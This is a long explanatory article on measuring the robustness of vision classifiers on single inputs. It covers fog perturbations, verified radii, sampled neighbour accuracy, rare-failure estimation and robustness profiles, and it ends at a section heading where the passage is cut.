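# Using per-input robustness to debug vision models and find the conditions in which they fail

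## What does it mean for a model to be robust on one input?

Per-input robustness measures how much one input to a machine-learning model can change before the model's answer changes or becomes wrong. Researchers also call it local or pointwise robustness. Engineers compute it for many inputs to find those the model handles badly and see whether they have something in common, such as the weather when they were photographed. Vision models suit this kind of study because photographs of the same object vary with light, angle and weather, and a person can usually tell whether the object is still visible.

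### One road image in thickening fog

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

Suppose a car's camera photographs a road with a pedestrian at the edge, and a classifier has to choose between "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road". On the clear photograph, it scores them 6.0, 2.0 and 1.0, so it answers "pedestrian". An engineer then adds increasingly dense artificial fog in ten steps. As the pedestrian's outline fades, the "pedestrian" score falls and the "empty road" score rises. The two scores are 3.2 and 3.0 at step 4, and 2.7 and 3.4 at step 5. Somewhere between those steps they are equal, and that point lies on the model boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches from one class to another.

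People who look at the same series have no trouble with step 5. Suppose that at step 8 some of them still see a figure and others see only grey. Step 8 is then on the true boundary, the set of inputs where the correct answer changes or where competent people disagree about it. From step 5 to step 7 the model is wrong about pictures that people read correctly, so the fault is clearly the model's. Beyond step 8 a wrong answer is much weaker evidence of a fault in the model, because the picture may no longer contain the information needed to answer correctly. This is a problem with fog, which often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Only people can locate the true boundary, so *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, includes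 an experiment that measured how hard each distortion was for human observers.

A model can score one class far above the others on a clear photograph even when the photograph is close to the model's decision boundary. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, found many images that a model classified correctly and with high confidence but misclassified after a small rotation or shift. Measuring how robust a model is on an image therefore requires testing it on changed versions of that image.

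### Robust to what?

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which a classifier is locally robust on an image if it gives the same answer for every other image within a stated distance. The paper measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that labels the pedestrian "empty road" in the original image and under every small change still counts as robust. Other measures compare the model's answer on each altered image with the correct label, which someone has to supply.

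The images within that distance are one example of a perturbation set, the set of changes to an input that a robustness measurement considers. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, define it informally as the set of examples that count as equivalent to the original. Besides small pixel changes, they say a model should withstand changes such as graffiti on traffic signs and shifts in the weather. These are hard to write as equations, so they train a second model on pairs of original and altered images to generate them. By their definition, steps 1 to 7 of the fog series belong in the set because people still see the pedestrian, but steps 9 and 10 do not.

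The claim that a model is robust on an image has no meaning until someone specifies the set of perturbations. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), on pictures with five graded levels of damage. At the lightest level, DeiT-S classified 74.3% of images correctly under Gaussian noise, a random speckle over all the pixels, and 68.0% in fog, so there were at least 6 images in every 100 that it got right in the noise and wrong in the fog. At the heaviest level, it classified 16.1% correctly under noise and 38.3% in fog, so there were at least 22 in every 100 that it got wrong in the noise and right in the fog. The levels for fog and noise share no common scale, so these figures don't show which is the harder test,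 but they do show that a robustness claim has to state the strength of the change as well as its kind.

Training against one kind of change also does little to help with another. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred images. Its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but its accuracy on noisy images barely changed. The same model fine-tuned on noisy images gained almost nothing on blurred ones.

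Training on noisy images can make a classifier less accurate in fog, so robustness to fog has to be tested with fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Adding random noise to the training pictures raised a classifier's accuracy under one type of noise from 68% to 92% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 90% to 72%. Training on noise with the same frequency statistics as fog also cut accuracy in the densest fog, from 74% to 46%.

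The changes to include in the perturbation set depend on where the system will work. Engineers and regulators use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to operate. A 2026 European Union regulation, for instance, defines an automated-driving feature as an application designed for use within such a domain. If a delivery vehicle's domain includes light fog, the perturbation set should include it too. Light fog is still worth testing when the domain excludes fog, because the vehicle needs to detect that fog has arrived.

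### The same average, with different faults

Average accuracy is the share of test images that a model gets right. Average robust accuracy is the same share counted over altered versions of those images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark is of this second type. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, at five severities each to photographs from the ImageNet collection, then combined a model's errors into one number. They distinguish this from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that can be tailored to the model. Both averages are taken over a whole set of images.

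An invented example shows what such totals leave out. An engineer tests two models on 1,000 road images, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. She makes 20 versions of each image, including the original, by shifting it slightly and varying its brightness. Each model gets 18,000 of the 20,000 versions right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct versions of each clear image | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
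| Correct versions of each foggy image | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average robust accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The models can also have the same average accuracy on the original images. Model B's is 90%, and so is Model A's if the failed versions include the original for 100 of the images. The two averages would then not distinguish the models, but the robustness values for single images would. Model A's value is 0.9 on every image, while Model B's is either 1 or 0, and all the images with a value of 0 show fog. A rule that keeps the car off the road in fog would remove all of Model B's errors, but Model A would still make errors on days without fog.

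Real models come fairly close to this. Yin and colleagues compared a classifier they trained on noisy images with another that filters the fine detail out of each image before classifying it. Their average accuracies over 15 kinds of image damage were 82.9% and 83.0%. In fog, the noise-trained model scored 72% and the filtering model 82%. The noise-trained model did better on other kinds of damage, such as impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values), where it scored 83% and the filtering model 60%.

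Splitting the average by weather would have exposed that difference, and it is worth doing whenever the weather has been recorded, but it is not always enough. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors, models that draw a box around each object and name it, on clear daytime scenes only, then tested them in real fog. One detector, YOLO11m, had a slightly higher average detection score over four object classes in fog, 0.688 compared with 0.682 out of a maximum of 1, but its pedestrian score fell from 0.639 to 0.573. The average hid this drop because buses and trucks scored better in the foggy set and every class counts equally, even though the set contains 23 buses and 238 people. Across the five detectors, the pedestrian score fell by 9% to 13%.

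The clear and foggy scenes in that comparison come from different datasets, so part of the change may be due to different streets or cameras. Adding fog to one image at a time avoids this problem because everything except the fog stays the same, but the fog is artificial.

Zhong and colleagues argue that estimating a model's overall robustness on a test set is like estimating how buggy a program is without locating any of the bugs. Measuring robustness on each input helps locate them. Their first example is a pair of bird photographs that the same model classifies correctly, so both count the same in average accuracy. When they rotate one photograph, the model's answers include "airplane", "cat" and "dog", and it labels only 49% of the altered versions correctly. It labels every altered version of the other photograph correctly. Zhong and colleagues also added rain and fog to scenes from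 a driving simulator. Of the scenes that a steering model had handled correctly, 45.8% were fragile, meaning that the model got fewer than three quarters of the altered versions right.

Searching for fragile images is only partly like debugging. A debugger helps a programmer find the line of code to rewrite. Zhong and colleagues search the inputs instead, because the network itself is largely uninterpretable. A fragile image is more like a failing test case than a located bug, and somebody still has to find which part of the network or gap in the training data caused the fragility.

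### Training, validation and production images

What an engineer can learn from per-input values also depends on where the images come from. Zhong and colleagues found that training samples, the labelled images from which the model learned, were nearly as likely to be fragile as test images. Under rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images fell below the three-quarters mark, against 42% of the test images. Fragile training images can point to a problem in the data, such as wrong labels or a shortage of foggy scenes, but engineers cannot use them to tell how the model will perform on new scenes.

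To do that, an engineer needs validation samples, which are labelled images that developers keep out of training. The labels let the engineer tell right answers from wrong ones on new scenes. Mahin and colleagues, for example, used 12,424 clear images for training, 1,757 for validation and a further 3,563 for a final test. But rare conditions are rare in validation data too. Foggy Driving, a test set of real foggy scenes, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). An accuracy of 80% measured on 101 images has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. It is also getting harder to be sure that a kind of damage is new to a model. According to *LAION-C*, most of the damage types in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on web images, where blur and compression marks are common. A high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the model saw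 similar damage in training.

Production samples are the images a deployed system receives in real use. They reach the engineer through telemetry, the data that the system records and sends back, including any inputs flagged for inspection. Some show conditions that nobody thought to collect data for. Because the images arrive without labels, the engineer can't tell whether the model's answer was right without further work, but can check whether it stays the same when the image changes slightly.

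Telemetry is useful only if someone can search it for the condition in question. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, faced this problem while investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the system fails to detect, or to warn the driver, that glare or airborne obscurants have degraded its cameras. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla told the investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged, and the investigators believe the count of these crashes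 may be too low as a result.

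## How is the robustness of one input measured?

An engineer can measure a model's robustness on an image in three ways: find the smallest change that alters the model's answer, count how many altered versions of the image the model gets right, or increase one condition, such as fog, until the model fails. These measures can differ on which of two images is more fragile. They also differ in whether they require a correct label, the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a lot of computing time.

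### The smallest change that alters the answer

The robustness radius of an image is the size of the smallest change, in a chosen distance, that changes the model's answer. If f(x) is the model's answer on image x and d is the distance, then

r(x) = the minimum of d(x, x′) over all images x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Researchers most often measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. A radius of 7 means that changing each pixel by at most 7 levels can alter the model's answer, and no smaller change can.

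*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) uses the critical epsilon, the largest change up to which the model's answer provably stays correct. In theory, it is only infinitesimally smaller than the radius. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) defines the critical epsilon only for images that the model classifies correctly, so a wrong answer that stays the same when the image changes does not count as robustness.

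Nobody can test every image within a given distance, so engineers find a lower and an upper bound on the radius instead. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change that fools the model. DeepFool, for example, treats the model's boundary near the image as flat, steps to it, and repeats from the new point until the model's answer changes. If an attack succeeds with a change of 9 levels, the radius is at most 9, but it could be 3, because the attack may have missed a smaller change. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) explains that attacks therefore give upper bounds. A better attack can lower the upper bound without any change to the model.

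Formal verification gives the lower bound on the radius. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no image within a given distance changes the model's answer. If it proves this for a distance of 5 levels, the radius is more than 5, and no attack invented later can change that. A complete verifier that runs to the end either proves the image safe or establishes that a failure exists. An incomplete verifier uses approximations to save time, so when it can't prove the image safe, the engineer doesn't know whether a failure exists or the approximation was too loose.

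A lower bound also has to be proved, but CLEVER, a well-known method, only estimates it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that CLEVER's estimates are often higher than a known upper bound, which is impossible for a true lower bound.

Repeated halving brings the two bounds together. Suppose the radius for the pedestrian image lies somewhere between 0 and 16 levels:

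1. The engineer runs a complete verifier at 8 levels. It finds a failure, so the upper end drops to 8.
2. At 4 levels the verifier proves the image safe, so the lower end rises to 4.
3. At 6 levels it proves the image safe again, and the lower end rises to 6.
4. At 7 levels it finds a failure. The radius lies between 6 and 7.

Each run halves the remaining gap. The method is sound because every image within 4 levels of the original is also within 8 levels, so a proof at one distance covers all smaller ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses this type of search, also between 0 and 16 levels, to choose test problems for each image. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts with an upper end of 0.01 and moves the whole interval up as long as the verifier can prove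 the upper end safe. It starts halving the interval once the verifier can no longer do so. It returns the lower end of the final interval, so any error underestimates the input's robustness.

The gap often stays open because verifiers run out of time or memory. Bosman and colleagues reduce wasted computation by testing several distances in parallel and stopping any run that another run's result has made unnecessary. But they write that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes existing verifiers as either slow or too imprecise when there are many inputs to check.

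### The share of altered versions that the model gets right

The radius depends only on the nearest image that fails, so it doesn't measure how common failures are. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and one image. The first classifier has the larger radius, but it misclassifies most of the images in the surrounding region. The second fails on an image closer to the original but has fewer failures overall. Someone worried about a deliberate attacker might prefer the first classifier, but the second is better if the changes come from weather and camera shake.

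Zhong and colleagues count failures directly. Their neighbour accuracy is the share of an image's altered versions, itself included, that the model gets right. With m altered versions,

neighbour accuracy = (correct answers on the original and its m versions) ÷ (m + 1)

The paper illustrates neighbour accuracy with two images that have five altered versions each. The model classifies the first image and four of its versions correctly, so that image's neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or about 83%. It misclassifies the second image and four of its versions, which gives 1/6, or about 17%. With a threshold of 0.75, the first image is robust and the second is fragile.

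Neighbour accuracy needs a correct label. Prediction stability does not, because it compares the model's answers with each other:

prediction stability = (altered versions with the same answer as the original) ÷ m

The first image has a prediction stability of 4/5. The second has the same value if the model gives the original and the four misclassified versions the same wrong label, because four of the five versions then agree with the original. If the model instead scatters those four versions over classes other than the one it gave the original, stability falls to 0, because the correctly classified version also disagrees with the original. Scattering seems to be common. Zhong and colleagues found that the lower an image's neighbour accuracy, the more classes the model's predictions were spread across, with rank correlations of at least 0.85 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.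 That makes stability a useful substitute when there are no labels, but an image will still score high if the model consistently gives it the same wrong label.

Both measures extend to models that output a number. In their steering tests, Zhong and colleagues counted an angle as correct if it was within a set tolerance.

### Worst case or probability?

The radius and the share of versions belong to two different ideas of robustness. Worst-case robustness at distance ε requires that

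f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Probabilistic robustness requires only that failures be rare enough:

the probability that f(x′) = f(x) is at least 1 − τ, for x′ drawn at random from a stated distribution

Here τ is the failure rate that the engineer will tolerate. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets the probability as a long-run frequency, the share of versions that would keep the right label if sampling went on forever, which the measured share estimates. This probability depends on the distribution of versions as well as on the model. The pedestrian image will score better if nine tenths of the sampled fog is light than if half of it is dense. A reported share therefore means little without a description of how the engineer drew the versions.

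The case for measuring the probability of failure is that worst-case robustness is a stricter standard than most applications need. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that when nobody is trying to fool the model, the images near a given one are not all equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. *PRBench* (2025) similarly argues that many applications need the risk of failure to be below some threshold rather than zero. Webb and colleagues use the example of a network that classifies objects in a car's path. The network will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, so a verifier that reports only that some failure exists gives the manufacturer very little useful information.

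Webb and colleagues also give the main objection to the probabilistic measure. An effective attacker doesn't choose changes at random, and may exploit failures so rare that sampling never finds them. In that case, the distance to the nearest failure matters more than how common failures are. The probabilistic measure is the better fit for fog, which no attacker controls, but distance may matter more for a sticker that an attacker designs and puts on a traffic sign.

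Mangal and colleagues' own definition would not help much with debugging because it gives one result for the whole network and does not show which inputs are fragile. A network meets the definition if its outputs are usually close for random pairs of nearby inputs drawn from everything it might receive. Their paper proposes the method but does not test it.

### How many versions are enough?

A share estimated from a sample has a sampling error. If the true share is p and the engineer draws m versions independently, the standard error is

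√(p(1 − p) ÷ m)

If the true share is 0.75, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06 with 50 versions and 0.11 with 15. Zhong and colleagues used 50 versions to train a detector of fragile images, because using more barely improved its results, and 15 for a quicker check that needs no labels.

The error matters most for images near the threshold. For example, an image with a true share of 0.85 is robust by the 0.75 rule, but with 15 versions it has about an 18% chance of scoring below 0.75 and being flagged by mistake. With 50 versions, the chance is about 3%. An engineer who flags images from a large set using 15 versions each should therefore draw more versions of the flagged images before concluding that they aren't robust.

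Stronger guarantees take far more computation. Baluta and colleagues calculate that the standard method needs over 55 million samples to estimate the share of failures to within 0.0005 with 99% confidence. For one large network, that would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. Their tool, PROVERO, reduces the computation by checking only whether the share of failures is below a chosen limit. It needs only the model's outputs, and it gives a yes or no answer with a stated probability of being wrong.

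PROVERO can also produce a hybrid of radius and share, the largest distance at which failures remain rarer than the chosen limit. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses binary search to find a similar distance. The search assumes that the share of failures rises with distance, which the paper describes as usually true but unproven. The assumption can fail because a larger region may add enough safe images to lower the share of failures.

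### Failures too rare for plain sampling

Suppose the model fails on one in 2.5 million random variations of the pedestrian image. A sample of 50 or even 50,000 variations will almost certainly contain no failures. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% would take roughly 250 million variations. Webb and colleagues solve this problem with multi-level splitting, a method from the statistics of rare events that replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones.

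The method needs a number that shows how close each version is to failing. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues take the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original answer. On the clear pedestrian image, the scores were 6.0 for "pedestrian" and 2.0 for "cyclist", so this gap is −4.0. The model fails when the gap reaches 0. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 altered versions at random and compute the gap for each.
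2. Find the level that the top tenth of them reach, say −3.1. The chance of reaching it is about 0.1.
3. Discard the other nine tenths and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 versions again. Then make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would take it back below −3.1 or outside the permitted perturbations.
4. Find the level that the top tenth of the new versions reach, say −2.4. Repeat until the level gets to 0.
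5. Multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

The multiplication follows from the rule for conditional probabilities. With levels L₁, L₂ and so on, rising to 0,

P(gap ≥ 0) = P(gap ≥ L₁) × P(gap ≥ L₂, given gap ≥ L₁) × … × P(gap ≥ 0, given that the gap reached the level before)

If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the versions and 40% of the versions in the last round fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or one in 2.5 million, as in the example. Estimating a failure rate ten times lower takes one more round of splitting, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many versions.

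Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They checked 500 properties, all of which a formal verifier could settle, so they knew that 172 could fail and 328 could not. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per property, found no failure for 8 of the 172. Multi-level splitting found failures for all 172 and reported none for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

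The method also works on networks too large for the formal verifiers of the time. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, one estimate for one image took 5 to 15 minutes, which is practical for a few important images but not for a day's telemetry. As a by-product, the method produces a varied collection of altered images on which the model fails, which is useful for debugging.

When an image has no failures, the rounds would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report zero. Any failure the method finds is real, but a reported zero is only statistical evidence that failures are absent or extremely rare. The copies in step 3 start out identical, and too few random changes leave them too alike, which distorts the estimate. Images with more pixels need more changes. The method needs the network's class scores, which some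 commercial systems don't provide, but it doesn't need the network's weights.

### Why distance and probability rank inputs differently

Scher and Trügler (2022) conclude in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that the radius can't stand in for the probability that a prediction changes in real use, and that the two measures rank inputs differently.

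Their starting point is that realistic errors vary from one input to the next. A temperature sensor may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones, and an error can't push a percentage below 0. They therefore give each input its own distribution of perturbations, which has to come from somebody who knows the application. They draw N samples from that distribution, run the model on each, and count the answers that change:

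robustness of x = 1 − (samples whose answer differs from f(x)) ÷ N

This is prediction stability with a distribution made for the input. It needs no label and no access to the model's internals. One suggested use is in insurance. If a rejected customer challenges a model's decision, the insurer can check whether slightly different details would have changed it, even though nobody knows for certain what the correct decision was.

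The radius doesn't account for two things that affect this probability. One is the shape of the boundary. Suppose a model answers "fog" only if two readings are both above their limits, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error. For an input one standard deviation above the first limit and far above the second, the model still answers "fog" about 84% of the time. For an input one standard deviation above both limits, it does so about 71% of the time, because an error in either reading can change the answer. Both inputs are the same distance from the nearest boundary.

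The other is the direction of the errors. If two inputs are equally far from the same straight boundary, but one input's errors run mostly parallel to the boundary and the other's run mostly towards it, the model's answer will change much more often for the second. Scher and Trügler consider a simple fix, which is to measure robustness by how likely the nearest failing input is. This accounts for direction but not for shape, because it ignores every failing input except the nearest.

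They compared the measures on three problems. Two used standard small datasets, one of iris flower measurements and one of ionosphere radar readings with 32 numerical features. For each test input, they drew 10,000 samples and also computed the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. The resulting rankings partly disagreed. How well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the errors, and agreement was best at one size. That size depends on the classifier, and there is no reason to expect the errors in a real application to match it. The result on the iris data also changed when they assumed that errors in different measurements were correlated.

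The measures also differ for very robust inputs. Once an input is so far from the decision boundary that realistic errors never push it across, the probability that the model keeps its answer stays near 1, however much further away the input is. Ranking by distance therefore separates inputs that are equally safe in practice.

The third problem was to forecast fog at Graz airport in Austria. The model takes ten weather variables as input, rather than images, and predicts whether visibility at the airport is below 10 km, a much looser limit than the 1 km that meteorologists use to define fog. The variables come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of roughly 25 km squares. For every hour, ERA5 supplies a best guess of the weather and ten alternative versions. Scher and Trügler used the spread of the ten versions to estimate the size and correlation of the errors in each hour's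 data, so hours with more uncertain weather got wider distributions.

They then compared the results with distances computed by DeepFool. Many forecasts had a robustness of nearly 1, so the uncertainty in the weather data hardly affected them. Others were lower, but none was below 0.5, so no forecast was more likely to change than to stay the same. The DeepFool distances could not have shown this, because a distance can't be converted into a probability without a model of the errors. DeepFool only approximates the nearest failure, so some of the disagreement in the experiment may come from the algorithm, but the arguments about shape and direction hold even for exact distances.

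Scher and Trügler warn that their method suits only inputs with few features, since no sample could explore the whole region around an image with thousands of pixels. This rules out finding every failure, but it is less of a problem for estimating a probability, because the sampling error depends on the number of versions and not on the number of pixels. It is harder to write down a realistic distribution over so many pixels. Engineers usually avoid this by drawing a few quantities at random, such as fog density and brightness, and rendering the image from those, though the result is then only as realistic as the rendering.

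### Raising the fog until the model fails

Failure severity is the lowest level of a graded condition at which the model fails on a given image. If y is the correct label and x(k) is the image at level k,

failure severity = the smallest k for which f(x(k)) ≠ y

On the ten-step fog series, the failure severity is 5. This measure is easy to explain to people who don't work with models, and you can compare it directly with the step at which people stop seeing the pedestrian.

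The simplest search tests every step in order. A halving search is quicker, but it is reliable only if the model never recovers after it has failed. Suppose that on another photograph the model fails at step 3, is right from steps 4 to 7, and fails again from step 8. A halving search that tests steps 5, 7 and 8 finds the model right at the first two and wrong at the third, so it reports a failure severity of 8 when the true value is 3.

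Such recoveries are possible because fog changes several things at once. It lowers contrast, brightens dark areas and hides distant objects, and each of these changes can raise or lower the score of any class. As the fog thickens, the image can therefore cross the model's decision boundary more than once. Drawing a new random fog pattern at each step can add more crossings, so it helps to keep the pattern fixed and change only its density.

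The radius search doesn't have this difficulty because each region it tests contains all the smaller ones, whereas testing an image at fog step 5 doesn't cover the image at step 3. A verifier can combine the two approaches by checking every level up to a limit together. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) verified an aviation model against noise, brightness and contrast changes, and used the monotonicity of these changes to shorten the work. The model was highly sensitive to noise and slightly less so to brightness and contrast.

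In *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues show how much a coarse search can miss. They measure accuracy over a whole test set at graded levels of damage, and their robustness score is the share of levels at which accuracy stays above a limit. In one example, accuracy repeatedly dips below the limit and recovers. Ten evenly spaced levels miss the dips, so the network scores 100% when the true figure is about 50%. Their method tests more levels where the accuracy curve might cross the limit and skips the rest. For image compression on handwritten digits, it tested 17 levels in 39 minutes and gave a score of 4.5%. Testing 1,024 levels took over 39 hours and gave 4.6%. The method relies on an assumed value for how sharply the curve can bend, which the user has to choose.

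A curve of error against noise strength gives more information than a single failure level. Levene and Harris (2026) plot this curve for random input noise in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. At each strength, they add noise repeatedly, take the error that the network stays below 95% of the time, and divide it by the error without noise. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results and mark its knee, the point of sharpest bend before the steepest part. Below the knee, the error grows slowly. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with noise on every pixel, the error doubled at a noise strength of 0.15 and the knee was at 0.19. With noise on only a quarter of the pixels, the knee was at 0.33.

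Levene and Harris's curves fitted well on all five datasets, but the knee is not a dependable safety limit. On data about cancer deaths, the error at the knee was more than 17 times its starting value, so they recommend a limit of twice the starting error for that kind of problem. They recommend the knee for classifiers, but with noise on every feature, the knee for their breast cancer classifier was at a noise strength of zero, which would permit no noise. Their ranking of the five networks is also hard to use because it compares the shapes of the curves without their heights. It places the cancer-deaths network first, although that network's error doubled at weaker noise than any other network's.

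Levene and Harris compute their curves over whole datasets, so the curves can't identify a fragile image. An engineer can draw the same kind of curve for one image by making 50 versions at each fog step, with different fog patterns and small shifts, and plotting neighbour accuracy against density. The failure severity is the first step at which neighbour accuracy drops below 0.75. This measure is less sensitive to one unlucky rendering than a single test per step, and the plot shows any recovery at a higher density.

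### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | Correct label | Access to weights | Compute for one image | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, from an attack | Only to check the original answer | Usually | Low to moderate | A failure exists at this distance | Nearer failures, and how common failures are |
| Radius, from a completed verification | Only to check the original answer | Yes | High, and often too high for large networks | No failure exists within this distance | How common failures are further out |
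| Neighbour accuracy | Yes | No | One model run per version | An estimate with a known sampling error | Rare failures, and changes outside the sampled distribution |
| Prediction stability | No | No | One model run per version | An estimate with a known sampling error | The same, and answers that are consistently wrong |
| Failure probability, from multi-level splitting | No | No, but it needs class scores | Seconds to minutes | Any failure found is real | Failures rarer than the chosen minimum |
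| Failure severity | Yes | No | One model run per level, or more with repeated versions | The model fails at the reported level | Failures at untested levels |

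## What does the spread of robustness over training and validation data show?

A robustness profile is the distribution of per-input robustness values over a set of images. To build one, an engineer measures every image in the same way and plots the values. The plot shows how many images are fragile and how far they fall below the others. Sorting the values shows which images to inspect first.

### Building and reading a profile

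A histogram is the easiest plot to start with. Zhong and colleagues divided neighbour accuracy into 20 equal bins and counted the images in each. The two invented models both had an average robust accuracy of 90%, but Model A's histogram would have a single bar at 0.9, while Model B's would have a tall bar at 1 for the clear images and a short one at 0 for the foggy ones.

A cumulative curve avoids the choice of bins. For radii, it is

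F(ε) = (images whose radius is at most ε) ÷ (all images measured)

and 1 − F(ε) is the robust accuracy at distance ε. Suppose the radii of ten road images, in brightness levels, are 2, 3, 3, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 20. The curve reaches 0.3 at 3 levels, stays flat until 9, and then climbs to 1 at 20. Robust accuracy at 5 levels is therefore 70%. The median radius of 10.5 gives no hint of the three weak images, but the flat stretch separates them from the rest, and the engineer can check whether they have anything in common.

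A robustness profile should use only one measure. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) plots one network's error rates under attacks and under random changes as separate curves, because an image counts as non-robust under attack if the attack finds even one version that the network gets wrong.

The images with the lowest robustness values, the lower tail, matter most for debugging, but a small sample measures them worst. If 1% of road images show dense fog, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) uses learning theory to calculate how many images an engineer must check to support a guarantee about images outside the sample. The method works with both verifiers and attacks.

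Plotting training and validation profiles on the same axes shows whether robustness carries over to new images. If the validation profile has a much heavier lower tail, the training profile overstates robustness on new scenes. If the lower tails match, the fragile training images are useful for finding causes, since there are usually more of them and they already have labels. Foggy scenes in both lower tails would suggest that the model handles fog badly even after training on some foggy images, perhaps because there were too few.

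A profile can also get worse while accuracy stays nearly the same. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that a network's boundary kept moving closer to both training and test images late in training, when accuracy barely changed.

### Verified profiles of twelve digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues built profiles from verified radii for 12 networks that classify digits in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took the first 100 training and first 100 test images and kept those that each network classified correctly, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched 200 distances between 0.001 and 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness.

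The ranking of the networks depends on the distance. At 0.012, or about 3 brightness levels out of 255, the network net had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and relu_4_1024 had 93%. At 0.04, or about 10 levels, net had 49% and relu_4_1024 had 66%. Many earlier studies used only the distance 0.012, which would favour net. The cumulative curves show that relu_4_1024 has a few very fragile images but a much higher median robustness than net.

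Leaving out misclassified images makes a network look more robust than it is. The least accurate of the 12 networks misclassified 24 of the 100 test images, yet its curve starts at a robust accuracy of 100%. The omitted images are probably among the most fragile, since *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving each misclassified image a value of 0. With this change, net and relu_4_1024 have robust accuracies of 99% and about 86% at the shorter distance, and about 49% and 61% at the longer one, so their ranking still reverses.

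Eleven of the 12 profiles were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could let engineers estimate a network's robustness without verifying many images. They compared the 100 training images with 400 others on five networks and found no significant difference.

However, the log-normal fit is unreliable in the lower tail. For relu_9_200, one of the 11 networks, the 95 training radii have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with those values would put fewer than one image in a million below 0.005, but the smallest recorded radius is 0.003. This value could be too low if the verifier ran out of time, but the statistical test would not detect the outlier even if it were real. One image in 95 moves the cumulative curve by about 1 percentage point, and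 with so few images the test rejects a fit only when the gap reaches about 14 points.

The study also found no significant difference between the training and test profiles of any network. With about 100 images in each set, the curves would have to be about 19 points apart somewhere to differ significantly. The average radius was higher on the training images for 10 of the 12 networks and the same for the other two. Every network used the same images, so the training images may have been a little easier, but the study can't rule out a small loss of robustness on new images.

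An engineer can also split a profile by class. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the profiles of different digits in most of the MNIST classifiers they tested. With weather labels, an engineer could split a profile of road images by weather in the same way.

### The cost of verified profiles

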